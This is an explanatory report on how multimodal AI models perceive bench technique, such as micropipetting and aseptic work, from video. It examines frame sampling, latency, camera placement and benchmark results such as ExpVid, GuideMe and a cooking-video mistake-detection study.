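# How well multimodal AI models perceive laboratory technique from video

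## What good bench technique looks like and how a model is shown it

Laboratory technique is the manual skill of carrying out an experiment, such as measuring liquids, moving them between containers, and keeping microbes out of a culture. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames and text as input and answers in text. Several research groups now give VLMs video of people doing bench work and ask what the person did, what should come next, or what went wrong. Bench work is hard to follow on video. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions about filmed experiments, cites volumes of a few microlitres (millionths of a litre), small tools that hands and vessels often hide, and early steps whose effects appear only much later.

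Whether models can perceive technique matters because much bench skill never reaches the written protocol. Scientists learn it by practice, and academic laboratories lose it as staff leave, according to *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025), which presents an AI agent that links protocols to video and speech from the bench. The start-up Transfyr has its AI write a sentence for every few seconds of footage, to capture the hidden factors that make some experiments succeed and others fail (Zimmer, 2026, *The New York Times*). *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) connects a VLM to smart glasses so that it can guide a worker through a protocol, warn of a lapse and keep a record for coaching novices. The same ability bears on AI risk. A chatbot can already explain a procedure in writing, so if untrained people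 are held back by a lack of hand skill, it matters whether a model watching them could correct them as a supervisor would. Whether the model notices mistakes is a narrower question than how much it helps overall, which is what trials with novices measure.

### One transfer, movement by movement

One routine laboratory job is adding 500 microlitres (half a millilitre) of medium, the nutrient liquid in which cells grow, to a small dish of harmless cells. The worker sits at a biological safety cabinet, a glass-fronted work space in which filtered air flows down over the work surface, and uses a micropipette, a hand-held device with a volume dial, a thumb-driven plunger and a disposable plastic tip. The movements described below follow a training script from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Forward Pipetting Technique with a Manual Micropipette*, which demonstrates a 500-microlitre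 transfer.

The worker first picks a pipette whose range includes the volume, here 100 to 1,000 microlitres, and turns the dial until the display reads 500. If the pipette has a lock, the worker releases it before turning the dial and sets it again afterwards. If the worker misreads a digit or leaves the dial at the last job's setting, the pipette will deliver the wrong volume, however well the worker performs the later steps. A camera can easily record a hand turning the dial, but the number is harder to record because the digits are a few millimetres high and fingers or the angle of the pipette may hide them.

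Next, the worker attaches a tip by pushing the pipette straight down into one in the box, firmly and without wobbling. The worker then lifts the pipette away and checks the fit by eye, because a badly seated tip leaks. Video shows the push clearly but hardly shows the seal.

Drawing up liquid depends on the plunger's two stops, which the worker feels more than sees. Pressing to the first, soft stop pushes out a volume of air equal to the number on the dial. Pressing on to the second, hard stop pushes out extra air, which clears the last of the liquid when emptying the tip. To draw up medium, the worker presses to the first stop, lowers the tip just under the surface, lets the plunger rise slowly, and waits a second before lifting the tip out. The CDC also recommends wetting a new tip beforehand by drawing up and expelling the liquid at least three times.

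A worker who releases the plunger from the second stop draws too much liquid. A tip held too deep carries extra liquid on its outside, and one held too shallow sucks in air, as the University of York also warns in its teaching notes. The thumb travels only a few millimetres between the two stops and nothing visible marks the first one, so a camera is unlikely to show which stop the worker started from. The result is easier to see, because both institutions tell the worker to inspect the filled tip for air bubbles, and the liquid then stands still in clear plastic, often at eye level.

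Even when a video clearly shows the plunger pressed past the first stop, whether that is a mistake depends on which pipetting method the protocol specifies. *Revisiting the Micropipetting Techniques in Biomedical Sciences* divides pipetting into forward and reverse methods. In reverse pipetting, the worker deliberately presses to the second stop before drawing up liquid, then leaves the surplus in the tip.

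To dispense, the worker rests the tip at an angle against the inner wall of the vessel, presses the plunger slowly to the first stop, waits a second, presses to the second stop, and keeps the plunger down while sliding the tip out. Stopping at the first stop leaves some liquid in the tip, and releasing the plunger too early draws liquid back in. A close camera may show a drop still hanging in the tip if the rim of the dish doesn't block the view.

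The worker then presses a separate lever to eject the tip into the waste and stands the pipette upright. The mistake to watch for is returning to the medium bottle with a tip that has already touched the cells. A used tip can look just like a new one, so the evidence is two draws with no ejection or new tip between them. If the waste container is out of frame, the video won't show the ejection.

Aseptic technique means working in a way that keeps unwanted microbes out of a culture or reagent. The laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher advises workers to wipe gloves and bottles with 70% ethanol, uncover a vessel only at the instant of use, and keep the pipette tip from touching anything unsterile, including the outer edge of the bottle's threads. The appendix on safety cabinets in the US government's biosafety manual, *BMBL 6 Appendix A*, adds that workers should move their arms slowly and straight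 in and out, because a sweeping motion breaks the curtain of air at the front. They should also wait about a minute after putting their hands inside before touching anything. Almost any camera would record a movement as large as an arm passing over an open dish, but a tip brushing a thread is harder to capture because it lasts a fraction of a second and involves a gap of a millimetre or less.

The rules vary between laboratories. *BMBL 6 Appendix A* tells workers to hold the lid above the open dish, while Thermo Fisher allows a cap on the work surface if its opening faces down. *BMBL 6* also requires at least four inches between the work and the front grille, but *TC Best Practices*, from MIT's Galloway Lab, sets the minimum at three. Someone working three and a half inches from the grille would therefore break the first rule but not the second. Neither a model nor the expert who labels the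 video can judge such a case without the laboratory's own protocol.

### Five kinds of mistake

The slips in this one transfer fall into five groups, and each makes a different demand on the footage.

| Kind | Example in the medium transfer | What the video has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The worker never wipes the bottle with ethanol | The whole period in which the wiping could have happened |
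| Order | The worker opens the dish, then goes to draw up the medium | Both events and their times |
| Execution | The thumb passes the first stop before the draw | A few millimetres of thumb travel, or an overfull tip |
| Quantity | The dial stands at 550 instead of 500 | A legible display, or a readable level in the tip |
| Sterility | The tip touches the outside of the bottle neck | The moment of contact, from an angle that shows the gap |

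These categories of error overlap. Pressing a pipette's plunger too far is an error of execution that produces a wrong quantity, and reusing a tip is both an omitted step and a breach of sterility. Researchers also classify errors differently. Cong and colleagues had experts label errors in their videos with terms such as sterile breach, step mismatch and timing deviation. Among the categories used here, a wrong waiting time fits best under quantity, since it is a number in the protocol. Xu and colleagues ask separately about tools, materials, quantities, operations, step order and missing steps, but none of their ten question types concerns sterility. A model may therefore score well on one set of questions without being tested on a whole group of mistakes.

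All five groups include both actions and states. An action is a movement over time, such as pressing a plunger or lifting a lid. A state is a condition at a given moment, such as a dial reading, a liquid level, a lid that is off or a cloudy flask. One sharp frame can be enough to judge a state, but judging an action usually takes several frames in the right order.

For *FineBio*, Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues (2024) filmed 32 people performing mock molecular biology with distilled water in place of reagents. They divided the work into steps averaging 14.3 seconds and hand operations averaging 0.9 seconds. Collecting a sample from a tube takes five operations: take the pipette, press it, insert it into the tube, release, and withdraw. The order matters because pressing before the tip goes in prepares the pipette to draw liquid, while pressing afterwards expels it. A still image of a thumb on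 the plunger could show either action. Yagi and colleagues labelled the operations but did not check whether the amount of liquid was right, so their labels describe actions much more fully than results.

The visible result of an action can sometimes stand in for the action when the camera missed it. If the liquid level in a dish has risen, somebody has dispensed something. This works less well for contamination, because microbes need time to multiply. The Galloway Lab treats cloudy medium as a sign that a culture is probably contaminated, and a fuzzy white ball as a sign of fungus, but the medium still looks clear in the video of the lapse. Once the flask turns cloudy, its appearance doesn't show which movement let the microbes in.

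### From frames to a written answer

Cong and colleagues describe a VLM as typically combining a vision encoder, which processes images or video frames, with a language model, which interprets and generates text. In common designs, the encoder divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model already represents words, or pieces of words, as lists of numbers. Training brings the two sets of lists into a shared form, so the model can connect patches showing a pipette with the word "pipette" and with what people usually write about pipettes.

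For the medium transfer, the input might be frames from a ten-second clip, the protocol line "with a fresh tip, add 500 µL of medium to the dish and close the lid", and a question about whether the worker departed from it. The system converts all of this into one long sequence of lists of numbers. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The answer might be "The worker used the same tip as before."

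The model can base that answer on what it sees only if the frames go back to the previous draw and show that no new tip was fitted in between. Software normally gives the model only a selection of still images, so an operation lasting under a second can fall between two of them. The protocol text helps the model by specifying what to look for and what counts as correct, but it also makes guessing easier. A model that has read "close the lid" can write that the worker closed the lid even if no frame shows it.

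Live assistance repeats the same process on short segments of video. In Cong and colleagues' system, the glasses send segments of roughly 5 to 10 seconds to a server, the VLM compares each with the protocol, and the worker sees the next step or a warning on the display. Checking a finished recording is easier in one respect, because the software can go back and recheck an earlier moment.

### Cameras on the head and cameras on a stand

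Egocentric video comes from a camera the worker wears, such as one in smart glasses, while fixed-view video comes from a camera on or beside the bench. Yagi and colleagues recorded both at once, with one camera on the worker's head, four around the worker and one above.

*EgoExoMem* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared head-mounted and fixed cameras using about 2,600 four-option questions on paired videos of household activities, cooking and bicycle repair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, did better with the head camera on the state of an object, such as whole or sliced (56.4% correct, against 48.8% with the fixed camera). It did better with the fixed camera on where a person was at a given moment (72.2%, against 62.5% with the head camera). Supplying both views raised the average over all questions to 55.3%, from 52.2% with the head camera alone. But a second view also adds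 some irrelevant footage, and on object states the pair did slightly worse than the head camera alone.

The best camera position also depends on how much the worker moves. Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *EgoExo-Con* that head-worn video tends to show hands and objects more clearly when a person stays in one place, and that fixed video is steadier when the person walks around. Someone seated at a safety cabinet mostly stays in one place, which favours camera glasses for pipetting, but a trip to the incubator would favour a wall-mounted camera.

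Jung and colleagues also showed models the same event from each view and asked a yes-or-no question about whether it happened in that stretch of video. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 70% of the time from each camera but right from both only 52.3% of the time, so it contradicted itself on roughly 36% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 17%, and people on about 5%. GPT-5's consistency is only weak evidence that it sees better, since its accuracy was near 61% and a program that always answers yes would score 50% without ever contradicting itself. Newer models have since replaced both, and the videos showed everyday scenes, so we can infer little from these figures about what a current model can do at a bench. But they show why a result from one camera position may not carry over to another.

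A single camera also flattens depth, wherever it is placed, so a pipette can line up with a beaker on screen while being in front of it or behind it. *LabWorld* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rebuilds a three-dimensional scene from ordinary one-camera laboratory video. The paper compares two versions on five pipetting clips, one given information about how a pipette must enter and leave a vessel and one without it. Without that information, the rebuilt pipette matched the outline in the video better, with an overlap of 0.572 against 0.508, where 1 is perfect, but it met only 5 of 35 physical requirements, such as passing through the vessel's opening. The informed version met all 35, as it was built to do.

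Small objects and gloved hands also make technique harder to see. In the clips that Huang and colleagues made of people holding tubes on a vortex mixer, a machine that shakes the tubes, a tube was about 30 pixels long in a frame 960 pixels wide. Fingers covered it for so much of the time that the researchers estimated the position of its centre instead of comparing outlines.

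## What frame sampling, delay and camera position leave out

A camera recording 30 frames a second takes about nine images of a movement that lasts 0.3 seconds, such as a pipette tip brushing the neck of a bottle. A model may receive one of those images or none, because software usually selects a few frames and shrinks them first. The software may also cut the video into short segments and merge the model's descriptions of them into a summary. Any of these steps can remove the only evidence of a mistake, and even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive.

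### How often a short event lands on a frame

Frame sampling means choosing a small number of still images from a video to give to the model. Suppose the software takes one frame a second, and a pipette tip touches a bottle for 0.3 seconds at a random moment. There is a 30% chance that a frame shows the touch. At most one frame can show it, because frames are a second apart, and in a single image a tip moving towards the bottle looks much like a tip moving away.

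The average number of frames that show an event is the event's length divided by the interval between frames. When this number is below one, it is also the probability that at least one frame shows the event. At least one frame is guaranteed only if the interval is no longer than the event, and at least two only if it is no longer than half the event. To guarantee two frames of a 0.3-second touch, the software must take a frame at least every 0.15 seconds, or nearly seven a second.

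The table applies this rule to the touch and to a hand operation lasting 0.9 seconds, the average in the FineBio recordings of mock molecular biology experiments.

| Interval between frames | 0.3 s touch: one frame or more | 0.3 s touch: two or more | 0.9 s operation: one frame or more | 0.9 s operation: two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 15% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 1 s | 30% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
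| 0.5 s | 60% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 s | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If sampling skips an event, the frames before and after it can still reveal it when it leaves a lasting change, such as an emptied pipette tip. A brief touch leaves no visible change, so sparse sampling hurts detection of contact more than detection of a missing lid.

A model can depend heavily on seeing several moments of a step. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, trained a small VLM to judge whether a cook had finished a step. With the normal series of frames, the model confirmed 47.2% of steps done without mistakes at the right time. Shuffling the frames lowered this figure by 10 percentage points, and replacing them all with copies of the last frame lowered it to 0.7%. Part of that last drop may have occurred because the training data contained nothing like a row of identical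 images.

### Frame rates and image sizes in use

Research teams choose very different sampling rates. In *CREOLab*, Goto and Hasebe (2026) had VLMs caption short laboratory videos. Their software took seven evenly spaced frames from each six-second segment, or about one a second, so it would catch the 0.3-second touch roughly 30% of the time. They took four frames per segment for Meta's LLaMA-4, which accepted fewer images, and this lowers the chance to about 15%. Goto and Hasebe say that shorter intervals miss fewer changes, but that a model may not use every image in a long series.

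When a model takes a fixed number of frames per clip, the sampling rate falls as clips get longer. *Tacit*, a 2026 video encoder adapted to laboratory footage, uses 16 frames per clip in testing and 64 in training. Sixteen frames is four a second in a four-second clip but one a second in a 16-second clip. Chen gave the larger models in the cooking study 16 frames covering everything since the current step began. A minute into a step, evenly spread frames would be about four seconds apart, and the chance that one of them caught a 0.3-second event would be below 8%.

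Cong and colleagues' live system sends video from smart glasses at four frames a second. At that rate, the touch always appears in at least one frame, but it appears in two only 20% of the time.

Commercial models also differ in the video input they accept. Google's Gemini models take video directly and receive one frame per second by default. Google warns that this rate may lose detail in fast action, and it lets developers change the rate. Several newer versions, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects parts of a recording and loads them at a different frame rate or resolution. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google intends the mode for uses such as finding split-second changes that one frame per second would miss.

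The agentic mode should help most when the model has a cue for where to look. A protocol line such as "withdraw the tip without touching the neck" could direct it to each withdrawal. Without such a cue, if a touch falls between the first frames the model loads, it is unlikely to load more frames from that moment. Google still recommends the fixed rate for short clips in which every frame matters.

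The sampled frames lose detail when they are shrunk. Models divide text and images into units called tokens. According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens for a video frame by default and 1,120 for a separate still image. Developers can raise the video figure to 280, which Google recommends for small details and dense text. A laboratory that wants the model to read a pipette dial may therefore get better results by extracting one sharp frame and sending it as a still image.

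GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but not video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so the developer must cut the video into frames and choose the rate. By default, OpenAI keeps each image at its original size, up to very large limits, and accepts as many as 1,500 images per request. For GPT-5, the 2025 model that Goto and Hasebe focused on, it shrank a full-HD frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to about 1,365 by 768. GPT-6 Astra therefore receives some of the detail that was lost in older tests, though it may not make good use of it.

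The larger the frames, the fewer fit in a request. A full-HD frame uses about 2,450 tokens in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's formula, so a request's limit of 922,000 input tokens allows roughly 375 frames. That covers about six minutes of video at one frame a second, or less than 40 seconds at ten. At the standard price of $10 per million input tokens, one minute of bench work at ten full-HD frames a second would cost about $15, if the developer splits it into requests small enough to avoid the surcharge on long ones.

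Anthropic's *Vision* guide also describes sending still images to Claude models, up to and including Claude Fable 5.2. For standard-tier models, Anthropic shrinks a full-HD image to 1,456 by 819 pixels. Anthropic's published limits for the high-resolution tier allow sides of up to 2,576 pixels, so a full-HD frame keeps its original size.

### What segments and summaries remove

When a video is too long for one request, software can split it into segments and have the model caption each one. Goto and Hasebe's system used six-second segments that overlapped by one second, then merged the captions into a description of about three steps. Their videos averaged 22.9 seconds, or about five segments. A step in the FineBio recordings averages 14.3 seconds, so a system with these settings would usually split it across four segments and never show the model the whole step at once.

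Merging uses only the captions, so the summary can't recover a detail they leave out. This is a particular problem when the mistake is a skipped step. Suppose one segment shows the worker drawing medium, the next shows the same tip entering a dish of cells, and a third shows it back in the medium bottle. Captions normally report what happened, so all three could be accurate without mentioning that the worker never changed the tip. The summary would then seem to describe repeated, correct transfers.

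Goto and Hasebe's system omitted essential steps and added steps that nobody had performed, more often when irrelevant objects lay on the bench. Because their scores apply to the final text, it's unclear how much of the loss came from sampling, captioning or merging. They suggest using each segment's content as context for the next, and adding a check that requests a new caption when the text and the video disagree.

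### What changes when the video is live

A model analyzing a recording can use later events to interpret earlier ones. For example, a blurred thumb movement is easier to judge once the next frames show an overfull pipette tip. A live system has only the video so far, and it sometimes has to decide before a mistake has happened. Failing to wipe a bottle, for instance, becomes a mistake only when the bottle goes into the cabinet. An earlier warning may interrupt a worker who was about to wipe it, but waiting until then is too late to prevent the mistake. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026), a study of cooking videos, makes the general point that feedback after a task has failed may explain the failure but can't help the person recover in time.

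Delay shortens the useful period. With the 5- to 10-second segments that Cong and colleagues use, an event at the start of a segment may not reach the model for 10 seconds. On average, an event waits half a segment before it can be sent for analysis, and transmission and computing add to the delay.

Suppose a worker takes three seconds to move a used tip from the dish back to the medium bottle. A warning must arrive within those three seconds to prevent contamination. If the model processes video in five-second segments and answers instantly after each one, there is a 60% chance that a segment will end during the movement. With 10-second segments, the chance is 30%. If the answer takes two seconds, the segment must end within the first second of the movement, and the chances fall to 20% and 10%. The real chances of a timely warning are lower, because a segment that ends early in the movement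 may not show whether the worker is heading for the bottle or the waste container. A late warning can still save the experiment if it leads the worker to discard the bottle.

Shorter segments reduce the wait but give the model less context, unless the software also supplies earlier frames or a written record. They also require more calls to the model, which creates more chances for false alarms.

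Commercial services for live conversation impose their own limits. Google's Live API takes separate frames at one per second and works best at 768 by 768 pixels, according to Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* page. Fitting a full-HD frame into that square without cropping reduces it to 768 by 432, so a detail 10 pixels wide shrinks to 4. OpenAI's voice model for live conversation takes no images or video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page. GPT-6 Astra doesn't run on OpenAI's live or real-time endpoints, so a developer who wants it to watch a bench must keep sending it frames in ordinary requests.

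### Deciding when to speak

A live assistant must also judge when to stay silent. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 473 videos of cooking, object handling, everyday tasks and exercise. At each test moment, the model received the last 60 seconds of video and a text record of the guidance so far, then either gave advice or answered "Silent". Only some moments called for a response, such as the next instruction or a correction.

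The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice, calculated from the published results separately for the two kinds of moment.

| Model | Spoke when it should have been silent | Stayed silent when a response was due |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18% | 67% |

The models that missed fewer moments also interrupted more. A response counts in this table even if its content was wrong. Content was weakest when the model needed to point out an error, which is also when it mattered most. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 20.2 out of 100 in these cases, compared with 33.0 when the right response was a routine instruction. In one recording, the reference answer was to tell a cook to use a clean, dry measuring spoon, but most of the models that responded went on to a later step of the recipe.

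When Liu and colleagues widened the window of history from 30 to 120 seconds, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose from 40.3 to 47.6. The main test also gave each model a correct record of earlier guidance, which a real assistant wouldn't have. In a sample of 100 videos where each model had to rely on its own earlier answers instead, Gemini 3 Pro's missed responses rose from 23.1% to 36.4% of all test moments.

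Chen's study, published in November 2026, casts doubt on how well such scores measure vision. Chen used two sets of cooking videos, the Qualcomm Interactive Cooking Dataset and Ego-MC-Bench. Every five seconds, the software prompts the model to say whether the current step is complete and, if not, whether the cook has made a mistake. A reported mistake counts as correct if the report comes within 15 seconds of a labelled mistake. The mistake score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity (the share of real mistakes that the model reports) with precision (the share of its reports that are correct).

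A timer that raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, scores 0.373 on Ego-MC-Bench, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. The timer does well because an alarm counts as correct if it comes within 15 seconds of a mistake, so it gets credit for any mistake between 10 and 40 seconds into a step. It would be useless as an assistant because it interrupts every step longer than 25 seconds. The benchmarks capture this with a second measure, completion accuracy, on which the timer scores zero. This measure is the share of faultless steps that a model confirms within 15 seconds of their end without having raised an alarm.

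Chen therefore calculated the best combination of the two scores that any rule could reach without video. None of the 12 untrained models that Chen ran on the Qualcomm set beat it. One of them, Alibaba's 2026 model Qwen3.8-Max, confirmed 23.9% of faultless steps and had a mistake score of 0.189. On Ego-MC-Bench, Qwen3.8-Max narrowly beat the no-video rules. It confirmed 37.9% of faultless steps, and its mistake score of 0.324 was 0.025 above that of the best rule at the same completion accuracy. Chen also found that an assistant that never speaks would match or beat 11 of the 13 main GuideMe results on that benchmark's measures of speaking time.

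False alarms accounted for much of the weakness. Qwen3.8-Max raised at least one in 52.9% of the error-free steps in the Qualcomm set. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, did so in 56.3%, and in most of those steps it raised its first false alarm at the first check, when there was little to see.

Chen then trained Qwen3-VL-2B on pairs of moments from the same recording at the same elapsed time, one where the right answer was "yes" and one where it was "no", so the model couldn't tell them apart by timing alone. On Ego-MC-Bench, which supplied none of the training videos, completion accuracy rose from 14.4% to 59.0%. To check whether the model was using the video, Chen tested it on new pairs. It correctly picked the moment showing a finished step in at least 90% of completion pairs, but the moment showing a mistake in only 75% to 77% of mistake pairs. Guessing would give 50% on either kind.

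The trained model still reported only 18% of the mistakes in Ego-MC-Bench. Chen read 25 of its correctly timed alarms and found that 9 described the labelled mistake, 3 partly described it and 13 described something else. The model also raised a false alarm at 7.3% of the checks during faultless steps in the Qualcomm set. With a check every five seconds, that rate would produce more than 50 false alarms in an hour of faultless work, and a scientist would probably switch the assistant off.

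Neither study includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4, and cooking differs from bench work. Laboratory protocols are often more exact than recipes, which should help a model, but many of the movements are smaller. Still, the study designs would carry over easily to the lab. Given the timer result, a test of live warnings at the bench needs the same kind of comparison.

### Hands, glass and a moving head

When a worker holds a small tube in one hand and a pipette in the other, their fingers can hide the pipette tip throughout the movement, and a higher frame rate won't reveal it. A second camera helps if the hands block the two views at different times. If the tip is hidden from each camera 40% of the time, and the two blockages are independent, it is hidden from both only 16% of the time. The real gain will usually be smaller, because fingers wrapped around a tube hide it from most directions at once.

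Camera placement also involves a choice between detail and coverage. Goto and Hasebe used one tripod camera and adjusted its angle for each task to show fine hand movements, so the worker's whole body is not in view. They also limited the number of extra objects so everything would fit in the frame. The same framing at a safety cabinet might show the pipette tip clearly but leave out the waste container.

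A worker seated at a safety cabinet looks through its front glass while reaching in underneath, so a head-mounted camera also films through the glass. Reflections of room lights or a white coat can then appear as bright patches over the work, and clear plastic tips already have little contrast. A fixed camera inside the cabinet avoids the glass, but it takes up work space, needs disinfecting and must not obstruct the airflow. Goto and Hasebe recorded all their videos under ordinary room conditions, even for tasks normally done in a ventilated cabinet, so their results don't show how filming through the glass affects model performance.

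A head-worn camera also moves, which blurs the image. If the camera covers 90 degrees across 1,920 pixels and the worker turns at a gentle 30 degrees a second, the view shifts by half a degree during an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, smearing the image over about 11 pixels. That could erase the gap between a tip and a bottle neck, and a system that takes one frame a second has no frame from a moment before or after to use instead. OpenAI says its vision models may also misread fisheye images, which a wide-angle action camera can produce, and rotated text, such as the display on a tilted pipette.

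The head camera in the worker's glasses points roughly where the worker is looking. This is its greatest strength, but it can miss some mistakes that people are likely to make because they are looking elsewhere. If a sleeve passes over an open dish while the worker reads the protocol, the glasses may record the protocol instead of the dish, while a fixed camera would keep filming the dish.

*EgoExoMem* and *EgoExo-Con* compared head-worn and fixed cameras only on everyday activities. The FineBio recordings and the collection of Cong and colleagues have laboratory footage for a similar comparison. The latter has more than 200 sessions and includes both kinds of video from benches, tissue culture rooms and instrument bays, but its published scores don't separate the two views.

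## Recognising tools, materials, actions and missing steps

To judge a transfer of medium, a model has to recognise the pipette, the liquid, the movement and the protocol step being performed. ExpVid is a question set that tests these abilities separately. Xu and colleagues released it in October 2025 and revised it for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. A model that does well on one of ExpVid's ten tasks may barely beat guessing on another.

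### How ExpVid turns demonstrations into questions

The footage comes from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* (JoVE), a peer-reviewed journal that publishes protocols as narrated films with written articles. The films use fixed-view cameras and show experiments done properly. Xu and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rate transcripts of the narration for qualities such as clarity and completeness. They dropped unusually short and long films, and experts then chose 30 from each of 13 disciplines. The 390 videos last about eight minutes on average, and there are 7,800 questions about them at three levels.

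The first level uses clips of about 8 seconds, each matching one sentence of narration. Its 4,035 questions ask the model to identify a tool, a material, a quantity or an operation. The second level uses segments of about 48 seconds that cover several steps. Its 2,985 questions ask which steps appear, in what order, which one is missing and what comes next. The third level uses whole experiments, with 780 fill-in-the-blank questions about findings and their significance. GPT-5 filled 56.4% of the blanks correctly, but these questions depend heavily on scientific knowledge, so the score shows little about how well a model follows hand movements at a bench.

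For the short clips, DeepSeek-R1 took the correct answer from the narration and wrote three wrong options. For tools and materials, these had to be things that look similar, do a similar job or are easy to confuse. Its instructions give the example of a syringe, a dropper and a burette (a graduated glass tube with a tap) as alternatives to a pipette. Wrong operations use the same equipment as the right one, such as adding fresh medium to a plate instead of removing the old medium. Wrong quantities are realistic, but the instructions rule out very fine distinctions such as 5.0 against 5.2 millilitres. A good quantity score therefore doesn't mean a model would notice a small error on a pipette dial.

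Some of these rules may produce questions that nobody could answer from the video. For a common salt buffer, the suggested wrong options are saline, another buffer and purified water, all clear liquids. The expert check matters most in such cases. About 50 annotators with relevant training watched each full video and read its article, which took roughly 40 minutes per experiment. They then checked that the question could be answered from the footage, that the wording didn't reveal the answer and that only one option was correct.

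According to the conference version of the paper, this took 6 to 8 minutes for each short-clip question, while the October version gives 18 minutes. The conference version also adds Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, bringing the number of models to 20. The other models' and human participants' scores are the same in both versions.

### Scores by task

Xu and colleagues gave each model 8 frames from a short clip or 32 from a segment, sampled roughly once a second, and shrank every frame to 224 by 224 pixels. A detail 10 pixels wide in a full-HD frame would then be about one pixel wide. The scores therefore measure how well 2025 models perform on low-resolution images.

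| Task | Guessing | Untrained students | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 25% | 17.5% | 51.6% | 53.1% | 35.1% |
| Material | 25% | 15.9% | 37.8% | 45.9% | 34.3% |
| Quantity | 25% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Operation | 25% | 55.5% | 71.9% | 80.8% | 75.8% |
| Order of steps | 25% | 69.8% | 85.1% | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| Missing step | 19.3% | 45.6% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 19.8% |
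| Next step | 2.2% | 21.8% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 15.5% |
| Listing the steps shown (overlap score, 0 to 100) | – | 31.2 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 45.5 |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro column gives its results without extended reasoning. InternVL3-78B, a downloadable model from Shanghai AI Lab, scored highest of all the models on quantities and the order of steps, but it was far behind the two commercial models on tools and predicting the next step.

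GPT-5 predicted the next step correctly about half the time, which is encouraging for an assistant that displays instructions. The model has to choose from every step in the full protocol, so guessing would be right only about once in 50 attempts. Putting steps in order well doesn't guarantee this ability, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B ordered steps correctly 86.3% of the time but predicted the next one correctly only 0.3% of the time.

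### Finding the missing step

The missing-step task is the closest of the ten to catching an omission error. Xu and colleagues cut one step from the footage of a segment, and the model must identify the missing step by comparing the footage with a list of the segment's steps. A model that checks a worker against a protocol has to make the same comparison.

The best model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V, scored 27.2%, compared with 19.3% for guessing. Even this small lead may overstate how well the models recognised missing steps. Xu and colleagues never removed the last step of a segment, so the last option is always wrong. With five options, ruling out the last one raises the expected score for guessing from 20% to 25%.

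Models do much better on questions about the order of steps than on questions about missing steps, because the text of the ordering questions contains more clues. The films show experiments done properly, so the correct order is usually the one that makes sense, and a model with enough scientific knowledge can often pick it without watching the video. In a missing-step question, every step listed belongs in the protocol, so the list gives little indication of which one is missing.

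The scores for listing the steps shown suggest another reason for the difficulty. The score is the number of steps that appear in both the model's answer and the footage, divided by the number that appear in either. If a segment shows four steps and the model lists three of them plus one that isn't there, it scores three out of five, or 60. GPT-5 averaged 66.9, so errors of about this size were common, and wrongly listing one skipped step is enough to make a model miss the omission.

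The task differs from checking real work in two ways. It is easier because the model is told that exactly one step is missing, so it never has to decide whether a recording is faultless, and the score doesn't measure false alarms. It can also be harder because the person in the film did carry out the step, and only the footage of it was removed. If the cut removes the opening of a dish, the next frame shows an open dish, and a model could correctly infer that someone opened it. After a real omission, the dish would still be closed.

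### Human scores below guessing

To set a human baseline, Xu and colleagues recruited 15 undergraduates with no specialised background in biomedical or related sciences. They conclude that the leading commercial models clearly outperform the students, which is true on average but not for missing steps. GPT-5 averaged 53.3% on short clips against the students' 37.6%, and 57.5 on segments against 42.1. On missing steps, the students beat every model by at least 18 points.

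The students' scores on tools (17.5%) and materials (15.9%) are also strange, because guessing among four options should give about 25%. If they answered all 1,130 tool questions, random guessing would give a score between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 19 cases out of 20, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The conference version repeats the figures without explaining them.

The students may have scored below chance because they left questions blank. If they skipped 30% of the tool questions and 36% of the material questions and guessed at random on the rest, they would get almost exactly these scores. Or the wrong options may have misled them, for example if they chose a familiar name like "syringe" over the instrument's specialised name. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results without video give this second explanation some support, because it scored 21.4% on tools, also below chance. But it scored 33.0%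 on materials, so misleading options may not explain both of the students' results.

The students may have scored low on tools and materials mainly because they didn't know the names or were reluctant to guess, not because they couldn't see the items, so we can't conclude from their scores that GPT-5 sees tools better than people do. The missing-step comparison is more informative because it requires less specialised vocabulary, and any blank answers would have lowered the students' score. It could still favour the students if they watched the full video while the models received 32 small frames. A fairer test would give trained bench scientists the same frames as the models.

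### What the video adds

A text-only baseline is a model's score on the same questions without the video. Xu and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with video to its text-only baseline.

| Task | Without frames | With frames | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 21.4 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| Material | 33.0 | 50.1 | 17.1 |
| Quantity | 52.4 | 65.2 | 12.8 |
| Operation | 63.4 | 72.6 | 9.2 |
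| Order of steps | 79.6 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| Missing step | 16.1 | 24.1 | 8.0 |
| Next step | 5.8 | 40.2 | 34.4 |
| Listing the steps shown | 12.5 | 50.5 | 38.0 |

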